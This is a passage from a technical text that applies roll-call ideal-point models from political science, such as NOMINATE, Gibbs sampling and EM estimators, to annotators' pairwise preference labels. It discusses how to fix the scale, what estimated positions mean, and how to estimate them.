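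Free valence also removes the difference between having an ideal point and preferring a direction. Political scientists have long argued about this difference, which Lewis and King (1999) describe as a dispute between proximity models, in which voters prefer what is near them, and directional models, which use the inner product x·y instead of distance. Quadratic utility equals 2x·y − ‖y‖² − ‖x‖². A free c_y absorbs −‖y‖², and −‖x‖² doesn't affect the choice. The labels therefore can't show whether an annotator wants answers of a certain length or just prefers longer ones. Whether valence and location can be separated depends on what else the analyst assumes.

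With bell-shaped utility, valence can decide the choice of an annotator far from both responses. Suppose the response at 0 has one more unit of valence than the response at 1. With β again at 2.54, an annotator at 1 is indifferent between them in both models. For an annotator at 3, the quadratic model still gives the nearer response a net lead of 4 and a 98% chance of being chosen. In the bell-shaped model, the nearer response's lead from location is only 0.32, so valence outweighs it and the annotator picks the better response about two times in three. This matches the earlier guess that someone faced with two essays will stop judging by length and choose on other grounds. Pairs with a known difference in quality should therefore distinguish the two shapes better than pairs of equal quality. NOMINATE has no valence term, so analysts would need to write this version of the model themselves.

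### Annotators who prefer a direction

A vector model gives each annotator a direction in which responses keep getting better. The simplest version appears in MCMCpack's *Markov Chain Monte Carlo for a Pairwise Comparisons Model with Probit Link* (2021), part of a package of Bayesian estimators for the statistical language R. Its formula is

P(annotator i chooses j over j′) = Φ(α_i(θ_j − θ_j′)),

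where θ_j is the score of response j and α_i is a slope for the annotator. This α has nothing to do with the mixing weight in the previous comparison. When α_i is 1 for everyone, the formula is Thurstone's model, the probit relative of Bradley-Terry. The default prior for α_i has mean 0 and variance 4, so it allows negative slopes, for annotators who prefer the responses that score low. If θ measures length, people who like long answers get positive slopes and people who like short ones get negative slopes. A slope near zero is ambiguous, because it fits both an annotator who doesn't mind about length and one who clicks at random.

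Yu and Quinn (2022), in *A multidimensional pairwise comparison model for heterogeneous perceptions*, extended the idea to more than one dimension and applied it to the perceived truthfulness of public statements about COVID-19. The two-dimensional specification, as given in MCMCpack's *Markov Chain Monte Carlo for the Two-Dimensional Pairwise Comparisons Model*, is

P(annotator i chooses j over j′) = Φ(z_i·(θ_j − θ_j′)), with z_i = (cos γ_i, sin γ_i).

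Each item now has two scores with independent standard normal priors, and the unit vector z_i gives annotator i's weights on them. Its angle, γ_i, has a uniform prior between 0 and π/2. At 0 the annotator uses only the first score, at π/2 only the second, and at π/4 both weights are 0.71. Because every z_i has length 1, annotators can differ in the relative weights they give the two scores but not in how strongly their choices depend on the weighted sum.

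Angles between 0 and π/2 never produce a negative weight, so a higher score on either dimension never counts against an item. This suits judgements of truthfulness because people may rely on different signs that a statement is true, such as who made it or whether it cites figures, but they are all trying to pick the truer one.

Some annotators prefer longer responses and others prefer shorter ones. Suppose the second score is length, and two responses differ by one unit in length but have the same first score. The probability of choosing the longer response is Φ(sin γ), which lies between 50% and 84%. For an annotator who nearly always picks the shorter response, the best available angle is therefore 0, which would mean that length doesn't matter to them.

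Fitting the model could partly solve this by rotating the axes so that longer responses score higher on the second dimension and lower on the first. Annotators at angle 0 would then prefer short answers, and those at π/2 would prefer long ones. But everyone would still like responses that score higher on both dimensions. No angle in the quadrant is more than 45 degrees from that shared diagonal direction, so no annotator could give length more weight than they give the shared direction, and the model couldn't represent someone who chooses almost entirely by length. Letting γ take any angle on the full circle removes this limit, but the analyst then needs other restrictions to keep the axes from rotating or flipping.

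The linear factor model with one position per annotator is closely related to Yu and Quinn's model. It gives the annotator weights (1, x) on the two numbers c and λ, while Yu and Quinn's model gives weights (cos γ, sin γ) on the two scores. Drawn as arrows, these weights point the same way when x = tan γ, so the limit to one quadrant is the same as requiring x ≥ 0. In the factor model, the arrow also gets longer as x moves away from zero, so annotators at the extremes make more decisive choices on average.

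### Careless annotators and centrists

All these models need some way to represent annotators who pay less attention than others. The usual one is a reliability slope ρ_i that multiplies the whole lead. In the linear factor model this gives

log-odds of a over b = ρ_i[(c_a − c_b) + x_i·(λ_a − λ_b)].

An annotator with ρ = 1 follows the model unchanged, and one with ρ = 0 picks either response with equal probability. Voteview has a version of the quadratic model in which each legislator has a separate error variance, and dividing by the square root of that variance has the same effect as multiplying by ρ.

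Agarwal and colleagues use such a slope for reward learning, but without positions. The log-odds are β_s(r_a − r_b), where β_s is the competence of annotator s and runs from 1 for an ideal annotator, through 0 for a spammer, to −1 for an adversary. An annotator whose taste is the reverse of the majority's therefore gets a negative β. Agarwal and colleagues also describe BARP, a 2024 model by Ferrara and colleagues that adds an annotator-specific bonus for items from a certain group. This has the same form as c_y + x·λ_y, with a known λ that is 1 for items in the group and 0 for others.

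A reliability slope assumes that careless annotators still get easy comparisons right. If two responses differ by 5 in reward, an annotator with a slope of 0.8 chooses the better one 98% of the time. In Crowd-BT, an earlier model that Agarwal and colleagues compare with theirs, each annotator follows the shared rewards with some probability and the reversed rewards otherwise. An annotator who follows the shared rewards 90% of the time chooses the better response in only 89% of such pairs, and a larger gap can raise that to at most 90%. Crowd-BT therefore better describes people who misread the question or click the wrong button, while the slope better describes people who find the differences hard to see.

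Without either correction, the model can give a careless annotator the same position as a careful centrist. Suppose 20 pairs all have a slope of 2, so that annotators further to the right are more likely to choose the right-hand response. Ten pairs have a cutpoint at −1 and ten at 1. A careful annotator at 0 chooses the right-hand response with probability 0.88 in each of the first ten pairs and 0.12 in each of the others, so about nine times in the first set and once in the second. An annotator who tosses a coin chooses it about five times in each set. With these counts, both choose it ten times out of 20. When all the slopes are equal, the maximum-likelihood position depends only on this total, so the model puts both annotators at exactly 0.

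But their labels fit very differently. The average log loss, which is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.69 for predicting 50% every time, is about 0.37 for the careful centrist and 1.13 for the coin-tosser. A reliability slope uses this difference, and the coin-tosser's ρ would go to zero. The method fails if every cutpoint is at 0, because even a careful centrist then chooses at random. Lopsided pairs, which W-NOMINATE drops, therefore help identify who is paying attention. Pairs with one clearly wrong response work best, since a careful centrist rejects that response and a coin-tosser chooses it half the time.

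Under bell-shaped utility, a careless annotator can also look like an extreme one. Voteview shows that as a legislator's position moves towards infinity, the probability of every vote approaches one half. A position far from the centre can therefore fit random labels better than a central one. W-NOMINATE keeps positions between −1 and 1, and Bayesian versions use priors to discourage extreme positions, so a careless annotator's reported position may depend more on these constraints than on the labels.

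A low slope can reflect attention to another criterion rather than carelessness. Carroll and colleagues gave each legislator their own w in the bell-shaped model and found that legislators at the extremes were generally more sensitive to policy than those near the centre. They suggest that moderates are more open to considerations outside the liberal–conservative conflict. Likewise, an annotator who is checking the facts may have a low slope on length. In the quadratic model, a larger w has the same effect as a smaller error variance, so we can't distinguish weak interest from noise using labels on one dimension. Showing annotators some pairs again would help, because someone who follows another criterion should mostly repeat their earlier choices.

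The reliability slope ρ also multiplies both valence and taste. If an annotator ignores accuracy but strongly prefers short answers, the fit can combine a small ρ with a position far from zero, so that the product of the two is still large. An analyst who wants to remove careless annotators should look for people with both a small ρ and a small product.

### Which model to use

For most preference data, the linear factor model is a sensible starting point. It includes Bradley-Terry as a special case, can represent wrong answers without extreme locations, and allows opposite tastes. Reliability slopes are worth adding when annotators have labelled many pairs and some pairs have a clear answer. The bell-shaped model needs a much denser matrix to show its advantage.

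| Model | Use it when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic utility, no valence | Responses are about equally good and differ mainly in style or viewpoint | Treats differences in quality as differences in location |
| Quadratic utility with free valence (linear factor model) | Responses differ in both quality and taste, as in most preference data | Can't tell an ideal point from a preferred direction without further assumptions |
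| Bell-shaped utility (NOMINATE) | Many annotators label each pair, and some dislike both responses | Needs a dense matrix; the standard version has no valence |
| One-dimensional vector model with a slope per annotator | One attribute matters, and people may want more or less of it | A slope near zero can mean indifference or carelessness |
| Yu and Quinn's two-dimensional model | Everyone judges the same quality but relies on different signs of it | Can't represent people who choose mainly on a taste that others reverse |
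| Any of the first three with a reliability slope | Attention varies, and some pairs have off-centre cutpoints or a clearly wrong response | A low slope can also reflect interest in something the model leaves out |

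## Fixing the scale and saying what positions mean

A fit of the linear factor model might put one annotator at −0.8 and another at 1.3. Many other sets of numbers predict exactly the same choices, and more labels don't narrow them down, so the analyst has to pick one set by convention. Interpreting the numbers is a separate problem, because the fit shows which annotators choose alike but not why.

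### What the labels leave open

In one dimension, the linear factor model gives a response the reward c + xλ for an annotator at x. If an analyst doubles every x and halves every λ, the predictions stay the same. They also stay the same if the analyst flips the sign of every x and every λ, so the choice of which end to call the left is arbitrary. The analyst can also add 3 to every x without changing the predictions, provided they subtract 3λ from each response's c.

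The value of c therefore depends on where the analyst puts zero. Sorting responses by c ranks them by the taste of an annotator at zero. If zero is the average position, this ranking is a reasonable summary, but it doesn't measure quality separately from taste.

In two or more dimensions, the axes can also rotate without changing any probability. Luque and Sosa show this for a roll call with slope vector α and a legislator at β. If an orthogonal matrix Q rotates or reflects both, then (Qα)ᵀ(Qβ) = αᵀβ, so every probability stays the same. Suppose the two axes are brevity and warmth, an annotator is at (1, 1), and a pair of answers has slopes of (2, 0). The annotator's position then adds 2 to the log-odds. Rotating both vectors clockwise by 45 degrees moves the annotator to (1.41, 0) and changes the slopes to (1.41, −1.41). The position still adds 2, but the annotator now seems to have a single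 taste for answers that are both brief and warm, rather than two separate tastes.

In d dimensions, the positions are determined only up to an invertible linear transformation, which has d² free numbers, and a shift, which has d. The analyst therefore needs d(d + 1) restrictions, which is 2 in one dimension, 6 in two and 12 in three. Fixing all the coordinates of d + 1 annotators provides that many. In one dimension, placing two annotators at −1 and 1 sets the origin, the unit and the direction. In two dimensions, the analyst must fix three annotators at points that are not on one straight line.

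Another option is to give the positions a mean of zero and a variance of one in each dimension, with no correlation between dimensions. In two dimensions, this provides five of the six restrictions. It leaves open the angle of rotation and which end of each axis is positive. *Assessing differences in legislators' revealed preferences* (Lofland, Rodríguez and Moser, 2016) describes a common way to settle both, which is to set one roll call's slope on the second dimension to zero and fix the signs of two other slopes.

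### Anchors without party leaders

In their own analysis of the US Senate of 2001–02, Lofland and colleagues instead fixed the Republican leader at 1 and the Democratic leader at −1. Using the two party whips or the two most extreme senators made no difference to the results. But they had 633 roll calls with few missing votes, and everybody knew which side these senators were on.

Annotators make much riskier anchors. Suppose an analyst fixes two of them at −1 and 1, but their true positions are −0.1 and 0.1 on a scale where annotators' positions have a standard deviation of 1. This multiplies every position by ten, so a fairly ordinary annotator at 1 ends up at 10. If the two anchors have labelled few pairs, the analyst may even put them in the wrong order, which would reverse the scale.

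It is safer to standardise the positions of all annotators and use outside information only to choose the direction. If some annotators reported their views beforehand, as the participants in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* did, the analyst can use those reports. Otherwise, the analyst can fit the model to the real labels, then estimate the position of an invented annotator who always picks the shorter response. If this annotator is on the right, the analyst can flip the scale to put a taste for short answers on the left. In two dimensions, the analyst can rotate the space until this annotator lies on the first axis.

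Responses can also serve as anchors. The two-dimensional function in MCMCpack constrains the items being compared rather than the raters. Its example, with 65 simulated raters and 50 items, fixes one item at (2, 2) and another at (−2, −2), and constrains a third to be positive on the first dimension and negative on the second. The raters compare random pairs from all 50 items, so these three help to fix the space for the rest.

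For preference labels, a reference pair with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 would also fix the scale in one dimension. If the pair is a terse answer and a full one, an annotator at 0 is equally likely to choose either, and an annotator at 1 chooses the full one about 73% of the time. These units are easier to explain than standard deviations. But many annotators need to label the pair, because an error in its slope would stretch or shrink the whole scale.

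Jackman (2001), in *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*, notes that restrictions on votes help identify models with several dimensions and let researchers express prior beliefs about what the dimensions are. A researcher who wants the first dimension to be about length could write pairs of responses that differ only in length and set their slopes on the second dimension to zero. An annotator's first coordinate would then describe how they choose between the responses in those pairs.

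### Quality or location

Anchoring the annotators doesn't settle where the responses are. Suppose responses A and B are at 1 and 0, and A has 1 more unit of valence. Under quadratic utility, an annotator at x prefers A by

1 − (x − 1)² + x² = 2x.

If A and B are instead at 0.5 and −0.5 with equal valence, the lead is −(x − 0.5)² + (x + 0.5)², which is also 2x, so no annotator at any position would choose differently. Infinitely many combinations of positions and valences give this same lead.

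| Location of A | Location of B | A's advantage in valence | Log-odds of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2x |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2x |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2x |

In the top row, the responses are equally good and lie on opposite sides of the centre. In the bottom row, A is much better and both are far to the right. A developer who only needs to predict choices between A and B can ignore the difference between the rows. But concluding that A is better, or that B is centrist, requires information beyond the labels. If fact-checkers and editors find the two responses equally good, for example, an analyst could justify setting the valence difference to zero, which leaves only the top row.

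The ambiguity between quality and location is exact only under quadratic utility. With NOMINATE's bell-shaped utility and the previous section's settings (β = 2.54 and w = 1), the cutpoint is at 0 in both the top and middle rows, but the choice probabilities differ for annotators far from it. An annotator at −4 chooses A about half the time if A is at 0.5 and B is at −0.5. The same annotator chooses A 73% of the time if A is at 1 with the extra valence and B is at 0, even though B is closer. A large enough dataset could therefore separate quality from location, but only if the bell-shaped curve is correct.

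Whether a position can be read as an annotator's favourite point depends on the shape of the utility function. In *Roll Call Data and Ideal Points*, Kalandrakis (2006) considers legislators whose utility is strictly concave, meaning that it falls increasingly fast as policy moves away from their ideal point, though not necessarily at the same rate on both sides. For such legislators, if the locations of the alternatives are unknown, any set of ideal points can explain any voting record perfectly, even in one dimension. All the estimators he reviews avoid this problem by assuming that utility is symmetric. That assumption is doubtful for response length, because a reader may mind an answer that is 100 words too long much less than one that is 100 words too short.

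Choices reveal more about an annotator's ideal point when the locations of the answers are known. Suppose an annotator chooses a 100-word answer over a 50-word one, and a 200-word answer over a 400-word one. If length is all that matters and utility is symmetric, this person's ideal length is between 75 and 300 words. Without symmetry, it is still between 50 and 400. *Rationalizable voting* (Kalandrakis, 2010) provides an algorithm for checking whether a person's choices fit any concave utility function. However, these conditions don't allow for error. Someone who prefers both 50 and 200 words to 100 can't have a single ideal length, but one wrong click can produce that pattern.

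### Why locations don't carry over between prompts

The trade between valence and location becomes a bigger problem with many prompts, because annotators compare responses only with others to the same prompt. In one dimension, an analyst can move all of a prompt's responses to the right by t and add 2ty to the valence of each response at y without changing any annotator's utility differences between them. Since t can differ for each prompt, the analyst can learn from the labels only how far apart the responses to one prompt are, in units that depend on the anchors.

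Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of Australia and has answers of 20 and 60 words, while another asks how vaccines work and has answers of 300 and 340 words. Both pairs differ by 40 words. If length is the only dimension, the model can place both pairs at 20 and 60 and adjust valence to compensate. The 60-word answer about Australia would then appear longer than the 300-word answer about vaccines. A claim that one response is to the left of another is therefore meaningless if they answer different prompts, unless some further assumption links the prompts.

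One such assumption is that all responses have equal valence. The slope and intercept then determine both locations in a pair, if the noise has the same scale for all pairs. But this brings back the problem of wrong answers at extreme locations. Many analysts would instead centre the locations for each prompt so that they average zero. This is harmless as long as readers remember that every location is relative to the other responses to the same prompt. For example, a 300-word answer would count as terse if the alternatives were longer.

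In a legislature, the order of the votes links one proposal to the next. Clinton and Meirowitz (2001), in *Agenda Constrained Legislator Ideal Points and the Spatial Voting Model*, point out that a nay vote keeps the status quo, which is the last proposal that passed. They illustrate this with the first US Congress, which considered paying 3%, 4% or 6% interest on debt from the Revolutionary War. Suppose the existing rate was 6% and members voted on 3% before 4%. A vote for 4% would then raise the rate if the 3% proposal had passed, but lower it if that proposal had failed. Clinton and Meirowitz set each nay outcome equal to the last successful proposal, which ties the votes together and identifies the locations of the proposals. Standard estimators don't use this information, so shuffling the votes doesn't change their results.

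Prompts don't form a chain like this. Even when a conversation continues from the response an annotator chose, that response isn't an option on the next turn. Researchers could link prompts by adding the same refusal to every prompt's responses and fixing its location. But annotators would probably react differently to a refusal to explain how to pick a lock than to a refusal to explain photosynthesis. Researchers could also link prompts by using one function to predict locations from text for all of them, which doesn't require new labels.

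### Four readings of a position

The status quo also makes votes easier to interpret. Clinton and Meirowitz explain that a bill that changes only the minimum wage has the same location on defence spending as the status quo. The vote is then about the minimum wage. Two responses to a prompt have no shared baseline and usually differ in content, tone, length and correctness at once. If the longer responses in a dataset also tend to be more cautious, annotators who prefer length will get the same positions as annotators who prefer caution.

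Suppose the annotators on the left of a fitted scale tend to choose short, blunt answers. They may have different values, such as a belief that adults don't need lectures, or they may like short text. They may have read "helpful" in the instructions as "to the point", or they may be in a hurry and click on whichever response they finish reading first. An analyst would need new evidence to tell these explanations apart.

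| Reading of a position | Where it should show up | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Values | On contested questions, and in the same person's survey answers | Positions predict choices just as well on arithmetic problems |
| Taste in style | On most kinds of prompt, even when the content is the same | Positions don't predict choices between edited versions of one answer |
| Reading of the rubric | In labels made under the instructions, but less in what people choose for themselves | Positions stay the same after the instructions become more specific |
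| Labelling habit | In very fast labels, and on pairs with almost nothing to choose between | Positions stay the same when annotators have to read closely |

Values and style are the easiest to separate, because researchers can edit one while holding the other fixed. One set of pairs would give the same advice at two lengths, and another would give opposite advice in the same style and at the same length. If a position estimated from ordinary labels predicts choices on the first set but not the second, it measures style. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, positions seem more likely to measure style than values, because verbosity often contributed to the disagreements that *Diverging Preferences* examined. In data about political issues, people's own views clearly affect which responses they approve of, so the same model could recover those views instead.

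To test the rubric's effect, researchers should randomly assign annotators different instructions. Comparing two labelling teams that already use different instructions won't isolate this effect, because the teams may also differ in who joined them. Researchers can also ask the same annotators which response in each pair follows the guidelines better and which they would rather receive. If the annotators' positions are much more spread out on the first question than on the second, they probably disagree about the guidelines rather than about what they like.

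Senate rules can affect a senator's estimated position. Only a senator who was on the winning side can ask for a vote to be held again, so a majority leader who is about to lose a vote on ending debate sometimes switches sides in order to bring the issue back. Most other senators have no reason to do this, and it can make a leader look like a moderate. Lofland and colleagues found that both party leaders' positions seemed to change when control of the Senate passed from the Republicans to the Democrats in 2001. With logistic errors, which give less weight to unusual votes, the evidence for the Republican leader's change disappeared, but the evidence for the Democratic leader's remained.

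It is hard to distinguish an annotator who habitually picks the longer answer without reading it from one who likes detail. To separate them, researchers could put an obvious mistake in the middle of the longer response. A careful reader who likes detail should then often switch to the shorter one, while someone who isn't reading will still pick the longer one. Researchers could also repeat some pairs with the responses in the opposite order to catch annotators who favour one side of the screen.

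Written reasons could help with all four readings. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not and to briefly justify each decision. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. An annotator who prefers one date may be expressing a view about which history counts, and a written reason would reveal that view when the label alone would not.

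The study's main result is that on 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three people who judged them. Chua and colleagues relate this to differences in cultural and historical perspective. But participants accepted 65% of all the responses, and if each rating independently had a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have two or more such responses. The count therefore doesn't establish that perspectives differ, and the evidence for this has to come from the written reasons.

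The acceptance rate still helps us interpret forced choices. Participants accepted nearly two of the three responses on average. If they had to choose between two acceptable responses, they might well choose based on length or tone, even on prompts that the researchers designed to involve values.

### Naming a dimension

After fitting a model, analysts usually want to name each dimension. Luque and Sosa describe a common approach, which is to treat the slopes like factor loadings and look at the content of the votes with the largest ones. Votes with slopes near zero are also worth reading, because they may share a subject that the model doesn't capture. With preference labels, the analyst should read pairs rather than single responses, since only differences within a prompt have meaning. For each pair, the analyst can ask what the response favoured by annotators on the right has that the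 other lacks.

An analyst can easily find a theme in a handful of extreme pairs, so the name needs a test. The analyst could choose a name using half of the pairs, then give it to readers who haven't seen any labels. For each remaining pair, these readers would say which response better fits the name. If the name is good, their answers should match the signs of the slopes more often than chance. They should also do better than readers working from a simpler name, such as "longer", though many impressive-sounding names would probably fail this comparison.

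Analysts can also name a dimension after an annotator characteristic that correlates with it. But a correlation between position and age isn't enough to call the dimension a generational divide, because it only shows who holds each position. Older annotators might prefer formal answers, or they might have joined the project when the instructions were different. In two dimensions, an analyst can also rotate the axes until one lines up with a survey question. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the alignment isn't evidence that the dimension is about that question, because the rotation was chosen to make the correlation large.

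A close fit doesn't show that a dimension is meaningful either. *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* (Zeitlin and Coupette, 2025) discusses when people and items can be placed in a space so that each person is closer to the items they rank higher. For n people and m items, min(n, m − 1) dimensions are always enough. Three dimensions can therefore reproduce any rankings of four responses to a prompt, even if there are many annotators and they ranked at random. When there are as many dimensions as people, the proof gives each person a separate axis, so the space fits every ranking without representing anything people have in common.

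Conversely, a one-dimensional model can fit the votes of people who differ in two ways. Clinton and Meirowitz construct an example with three legislators and three proposals in two dimensions. One legislator votes for all three proposals, another opposes only the second, and the last supports only the third. A one-dimensional model with free cutpoints reproduces all nine votes. Similarly, if the annotators who like brief answers also like formal ones, a single dimension may fit well, but a name that mentions only brevity would leave out formality.

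Luque and Sosa also report an objection to naming dimensions from the content of votes. A dimension may cut across many subjects, as the liberal–conservative dimension does in Congress, and so have no single subject to be named after. For annotators, a dimension could combine a little length, caution and formality in every prompt. Then it may be more honest to publish a few typical pairs than to invent a name.

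### Different positions on different prompts

All of this assumes that each annotator has one position. But a programmer may want terse answers about code and thorough ones about medicine. A model that gives each annotator one position would put this person somewhere in the middle and predict both kinds of choice badly.

Political scientists have dealt with a similar objection about legislators. Moser, Rodríguez and Lofland (2021), in *Multiple Ideal Points*, let members of the US House have different positions in different policy areas, such as agriculture and defence, while keeping all the positions on a common scale. Two sets of votes have no roll calls in common, so fitting them separately would produce separate scales. Legislators who have the same position in both sets can serve as bridges between them. A model with d dimensions needs at least d + 1 bridges, for the same reason that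 it needs d + 1 anchors.

Lofland and colleagues estimated which senators were bridges, meaning that their positions stayed the same, instead of choosing them in advance. Their model gives each senator a position before control of the Senate changed, a position after it, and an indicator of whether the two are equal. It estimates the probability that a senator's position changed from 166 earlier and 467 later votes. They found at least weak evidence of a change for 14 of the 100 senators. In simulated data where nobody had changed, the method produced almost no false positives when it counted only probabilities above one half as changes.

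Such a model can detect an annotator's movement only relative to other annotators. If every annotator wants 200 more words on medical questions than on coding questions, the labels fit equally well if nobody moves and the medical pairs have different cutpoints, so everyone looks like a bridge with the same position in both domains. If 80% of annotators move by the same amount and 20% stay where they are, the model will probably estimate that the 20% moved in the opposite direction. To measure a shift that most annotators share, researchers would need to know the locations of the responses, for example from word counts.

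In *Explaining Differences in Voting Patterns Across Voting Domains Using Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, Lipman, Moser and Rodriguez (2023) examined which legislators change position between procedural votes and votes on final passage. They studied 21 consecutive Houses from 1973 to 2014, using 21 characteristics of members and their districts. Membership of the majority party was more likely than not to matter in 15 of the Houses, and in 14 of those, majority-party members were more likely to have the same position on both kinds of vote. Members from politically divided districts were more likely to have two positions, perhaps because they were under more pressure from voters.

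Most of the other characteristics mattered in at most one or two Houses, and some had opposite effects in different years, which is a good reason not to trust a single correlation between annotators' positions and their characteristics. The same method could still help with the four readings above. If researchers randomly assign annotators detailed or vague instructions, and those with detailed instructions are more likely to keep one position across prompt types, then the instructions must be responsible for some of the difference.

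Few preference datasets have enough labels per person to give each annotator a separate position for each of two prompt types. Lofland and colleagues had at least 166 votes, including a few absences, for nearly every senator in each period. The median annotator in Community Alignment would have only about 33 comparisons per prompt type, many of them on prompts that nobody else saw. With so few labels, it makes more sense to estimate differences between prompt types for groups of annotators than for individuals.

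## Estimating positions and checking the fit

At the start of a fit, the analyst knows neither the annotators' positions nor the slopes and intercepts of the pairs, but knowing one set would make the other easy to estimate. With the positions known, the analyst could estimate each pair's slope and intercept by regressing its labels on its annotators' positions. Each annotator's position would likewise be the only unknown in a separate regression if the slopes and intercepts were known. The main roll-call estimators all alternate between these two problems. They differ in how they handle uncertainty as they do so, which matters more for an annotator with 20 or 60 labels than for a legislator with 1,000 votes.

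### Alternating maximum likelihood and sampling

NOMINATE stands for Nominal Three-Step Estimation. The program starts with rough positions for the legislators. It holds these fixed and finds the outcome points for each roll call that make the recorded votes most probable. It then holds the outcome points fixed and does the same for each legislator's position. In the third step it re-estimates the parameters that all votes share, such as β in the bell-shaped utility. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. The program can settle on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so it is worth running it from several starting points.

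Standard errors are harder to get. Lewis and Poole noted in 2004 that these models have so many parameters that conventional methods are impractical. They instead used the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new votes from the fitted probabilities, refits the model to them, and repeats this many times. The spread of a legislator's position across the refits is the standard error. Drawing a hundred bootstrap samples requires a hundred extra fits, and the standard errors are only right if the model is correct.

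Maximum likelihood also works badly for pairs with few labels. If four annotators with different positions each choose by coin toss, eight of the 16 possible patterns are unanimous or split cleanly at some cutpoint. For a clean split, the likelihood keeps rising as the slope grows, so the best slope is infinite. NOMINATE's parameter limits keep the estimate finite, but it then depends more on the limits than on the labels.

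The priors in Clinton and colleagues' model keep the slopes finite. Their sampler uses a device that Albert and Chib published in 1993. Behind each label it assumes an unseen number, the latent utility, which varies normally around intercept + slope × position with a variance of 1. The annotator chooses the first response if the number is positive, which gives the probit model. An analyst who could see the latent utilities would need only ordinary linear regression. The sampler, a type known as a Gibbs sampler, therefore repeats three steps:

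1. For each label, draw a latent utility from its normal distribution, keeping only positive numbers if the annotator chose the first response and only negative ones otherwise.
2. For each pair, regress the latent utilities on the positions, combine the result with the prior, and draw a slope and intercept from the resulting distribution.
3. For each annotator, regress the latent utilities minus the intercepts on the slopes, combine the result with the prior, and draw a position.

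The analyst discards the early rounds and uses the spread of an annotator's remaining draws to measure the uncertainty in their position. This spread also reflects uncertainty about the pairs, because the values estimated for them change from round to round too.

Sampling is slow on large legislatures, but for most preference datasets speed is not a good reason to avoid it. In their 2026 paper on variational estimation, Seo and colleagues ran a standard R sampler for 120,000 rounds on 400 simulated legislators and 800 bills, which took nearly an hour. Each round draws 320,000 latent utilities. MultiPref has only about 40,000 labels, so the same number of rounds should take minutes if the software skips empty cells.

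### Faster approximations

Imai, Lo and Olmsted (2016), in *Fast Estimation of Ideal Points with Massive Data*, replaced the random draws with averages. Their expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm computes the expected latent utility behind each label, then updates the slopes, intercepts and positions with the same regressions as before. If intercept + slope × position is currently 0.5, the expected latent utility is 1.01 when the annotator chose the first response and −0.64 when they chose the second. The algorithm returns only the most probable set of values, so it needs a bootstrap for standard errors. Imai and colleagues also derived a version for ordered outcomes, which would suit labels that include ties.

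Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, extend this algorithm to handle votes that break a member's usual pattern, such as protest votes against their own party. They add a shift to each vote, which stays at zero unless the gap between the expected latent utility and the model's prediction exceeds a threshold. Above the threshold, the shift equals the whole gap, so the vote stops affecting the member's position. In one simulation, they reversed 80 of the 1,455 votes of each of four members on the far left. The ordinary EM algorithm moved these members towards the centre by more than 0.6, while the extended version kept its errors within 0.2. On real votes from the 2019–20 House, the extended version moved Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez from near the middle of the ranking to among the most liberal 4%.

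For annotators, the equivalent would be a few wrong clicks on pairs with steep slopes. But the proof that the positions remain identifiable assumes fewer than half the members cast any such vote, and most annotators probably misclick at some point. The method could also discard real evidence that someone is a moderate, and annotators have no public record like Ocasio-Cortez's to check the correction against.

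The 2025 version fills each empty cell in the vote matrix with the latent utility the model currently predicts. This doesn't change the final answer, but it slows convergence because the filled-in values agree with the annotator's current position. If an annotator has labelled 1% of the pairs and the slopes are similar, each round moves the position at most about 1% of the way to where the labels would put it. A program that stops when the changes become small may then leave most annotators close to their starting values. Summing only over the cells with labels avoids the problem. *Large-Scale Ideal Point Estimation* lists sparse matrices, standard errors and starting values among the things that widely available methods handle inefficiently.

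The 2026 method by Seo and colleagues does for the logit model what latent utilities do for the probit. It gives each label an unseen positive number w, which follows a Pólya-Gamma distribution. Once w is fixed, the label contributes

(y − ½)x − ½wx²

to the log-likelihood, apart from terms that don't involve x. Here x is intercept + slope × position, and y is 1 for the first response and 0 for the second. The expression is quadratic in x, so the problem becomes a linear regression in which w is the weight of the label. Each round has four steps:

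1. Compute the average weight of each label, which is 0.25 when x is near 0 and about 0.10 when x is 5.
2. Update a normal distribution for each pair's slope and intercept by weighted regression on the positions.
3. Update each position by weighted regression on the slopes and intercepts, allowing for their uncertainty.
4. Re-estimate how much slopes and intercepts vary across pairs.

The method is called variational because it approximates the joint distribution of the weights and the pair parameters by treating them as independent.

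A formula from Louis (1982) gives standard errors from a single fit. The regression treats the weights as observed, so it overstates how much information the labels carry. Louis's formula subtracts the information lost because the weights are unobserved. When x is 5, for example, the average weight is 0.099, but the label's information about x is only p(1 − p), or 0.007, so the formula subtracts the difference. The same formula gives wrong standard errors for an earlier variational method, because that method replaces the likelihood with a lower bound that has different curvature.

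Seo and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 simulated datasets with 400 legislators and 1,000 bills. The position estimates were practically identical, but the intervals differed. The 95% intervals from the Pólya-Gamma method contained the true position about 95% of the time for all legislators, while those from the earlier method contained it too rarely for the vast majority. The new standard errors also closely matched those from 100 bootstrap samples. They tended to be smaller than the Gibbs sampler's, especially for members near the centre, a difference that Seo and colleagues attribute to the sampler's priors.

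These are good results for Congress, but every simulated legislator in the coverage test had voted 1,000 times, so the intervals may not be right for an annotator with 50 labels. The method also puts no prior on positions, so an annotator who always chooses the right-hand response has no finite estimate. Because the method averages over the uncertainty in the pairs, it suits datasets with few labels per pair and many per annotator. When annotators have few labels too, their positions also need a distribution, as in the Gibbs sampler.

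| Estimator | Source of standard errors | Reported running time |
|---|---|---|
| NOMINATE | Parametric bootstrap | One further fit for each bootstrap sample |
| Gibbs sampler | Spread of the draws | Nearly an hour for 400 legislators and 800 bills |
| Fast EM | Parametric bootstrap | "Minutes instead of days", according to a short web summary, PoliSciData's *Faster Ideal Point Estimates with Less Wait for Political Scientists* |
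| Pólya-Gamma variational EM | Louis's formula, from one fit | Faster than bootstrapping the earlier variational method at every size from 800 to 2,000 bills |

Neural-network models such as *PAL* are trained by gradient descent instead, and a bootstrap or similar method is needed to estimate how precise their positions are.

### How many labels a position needs

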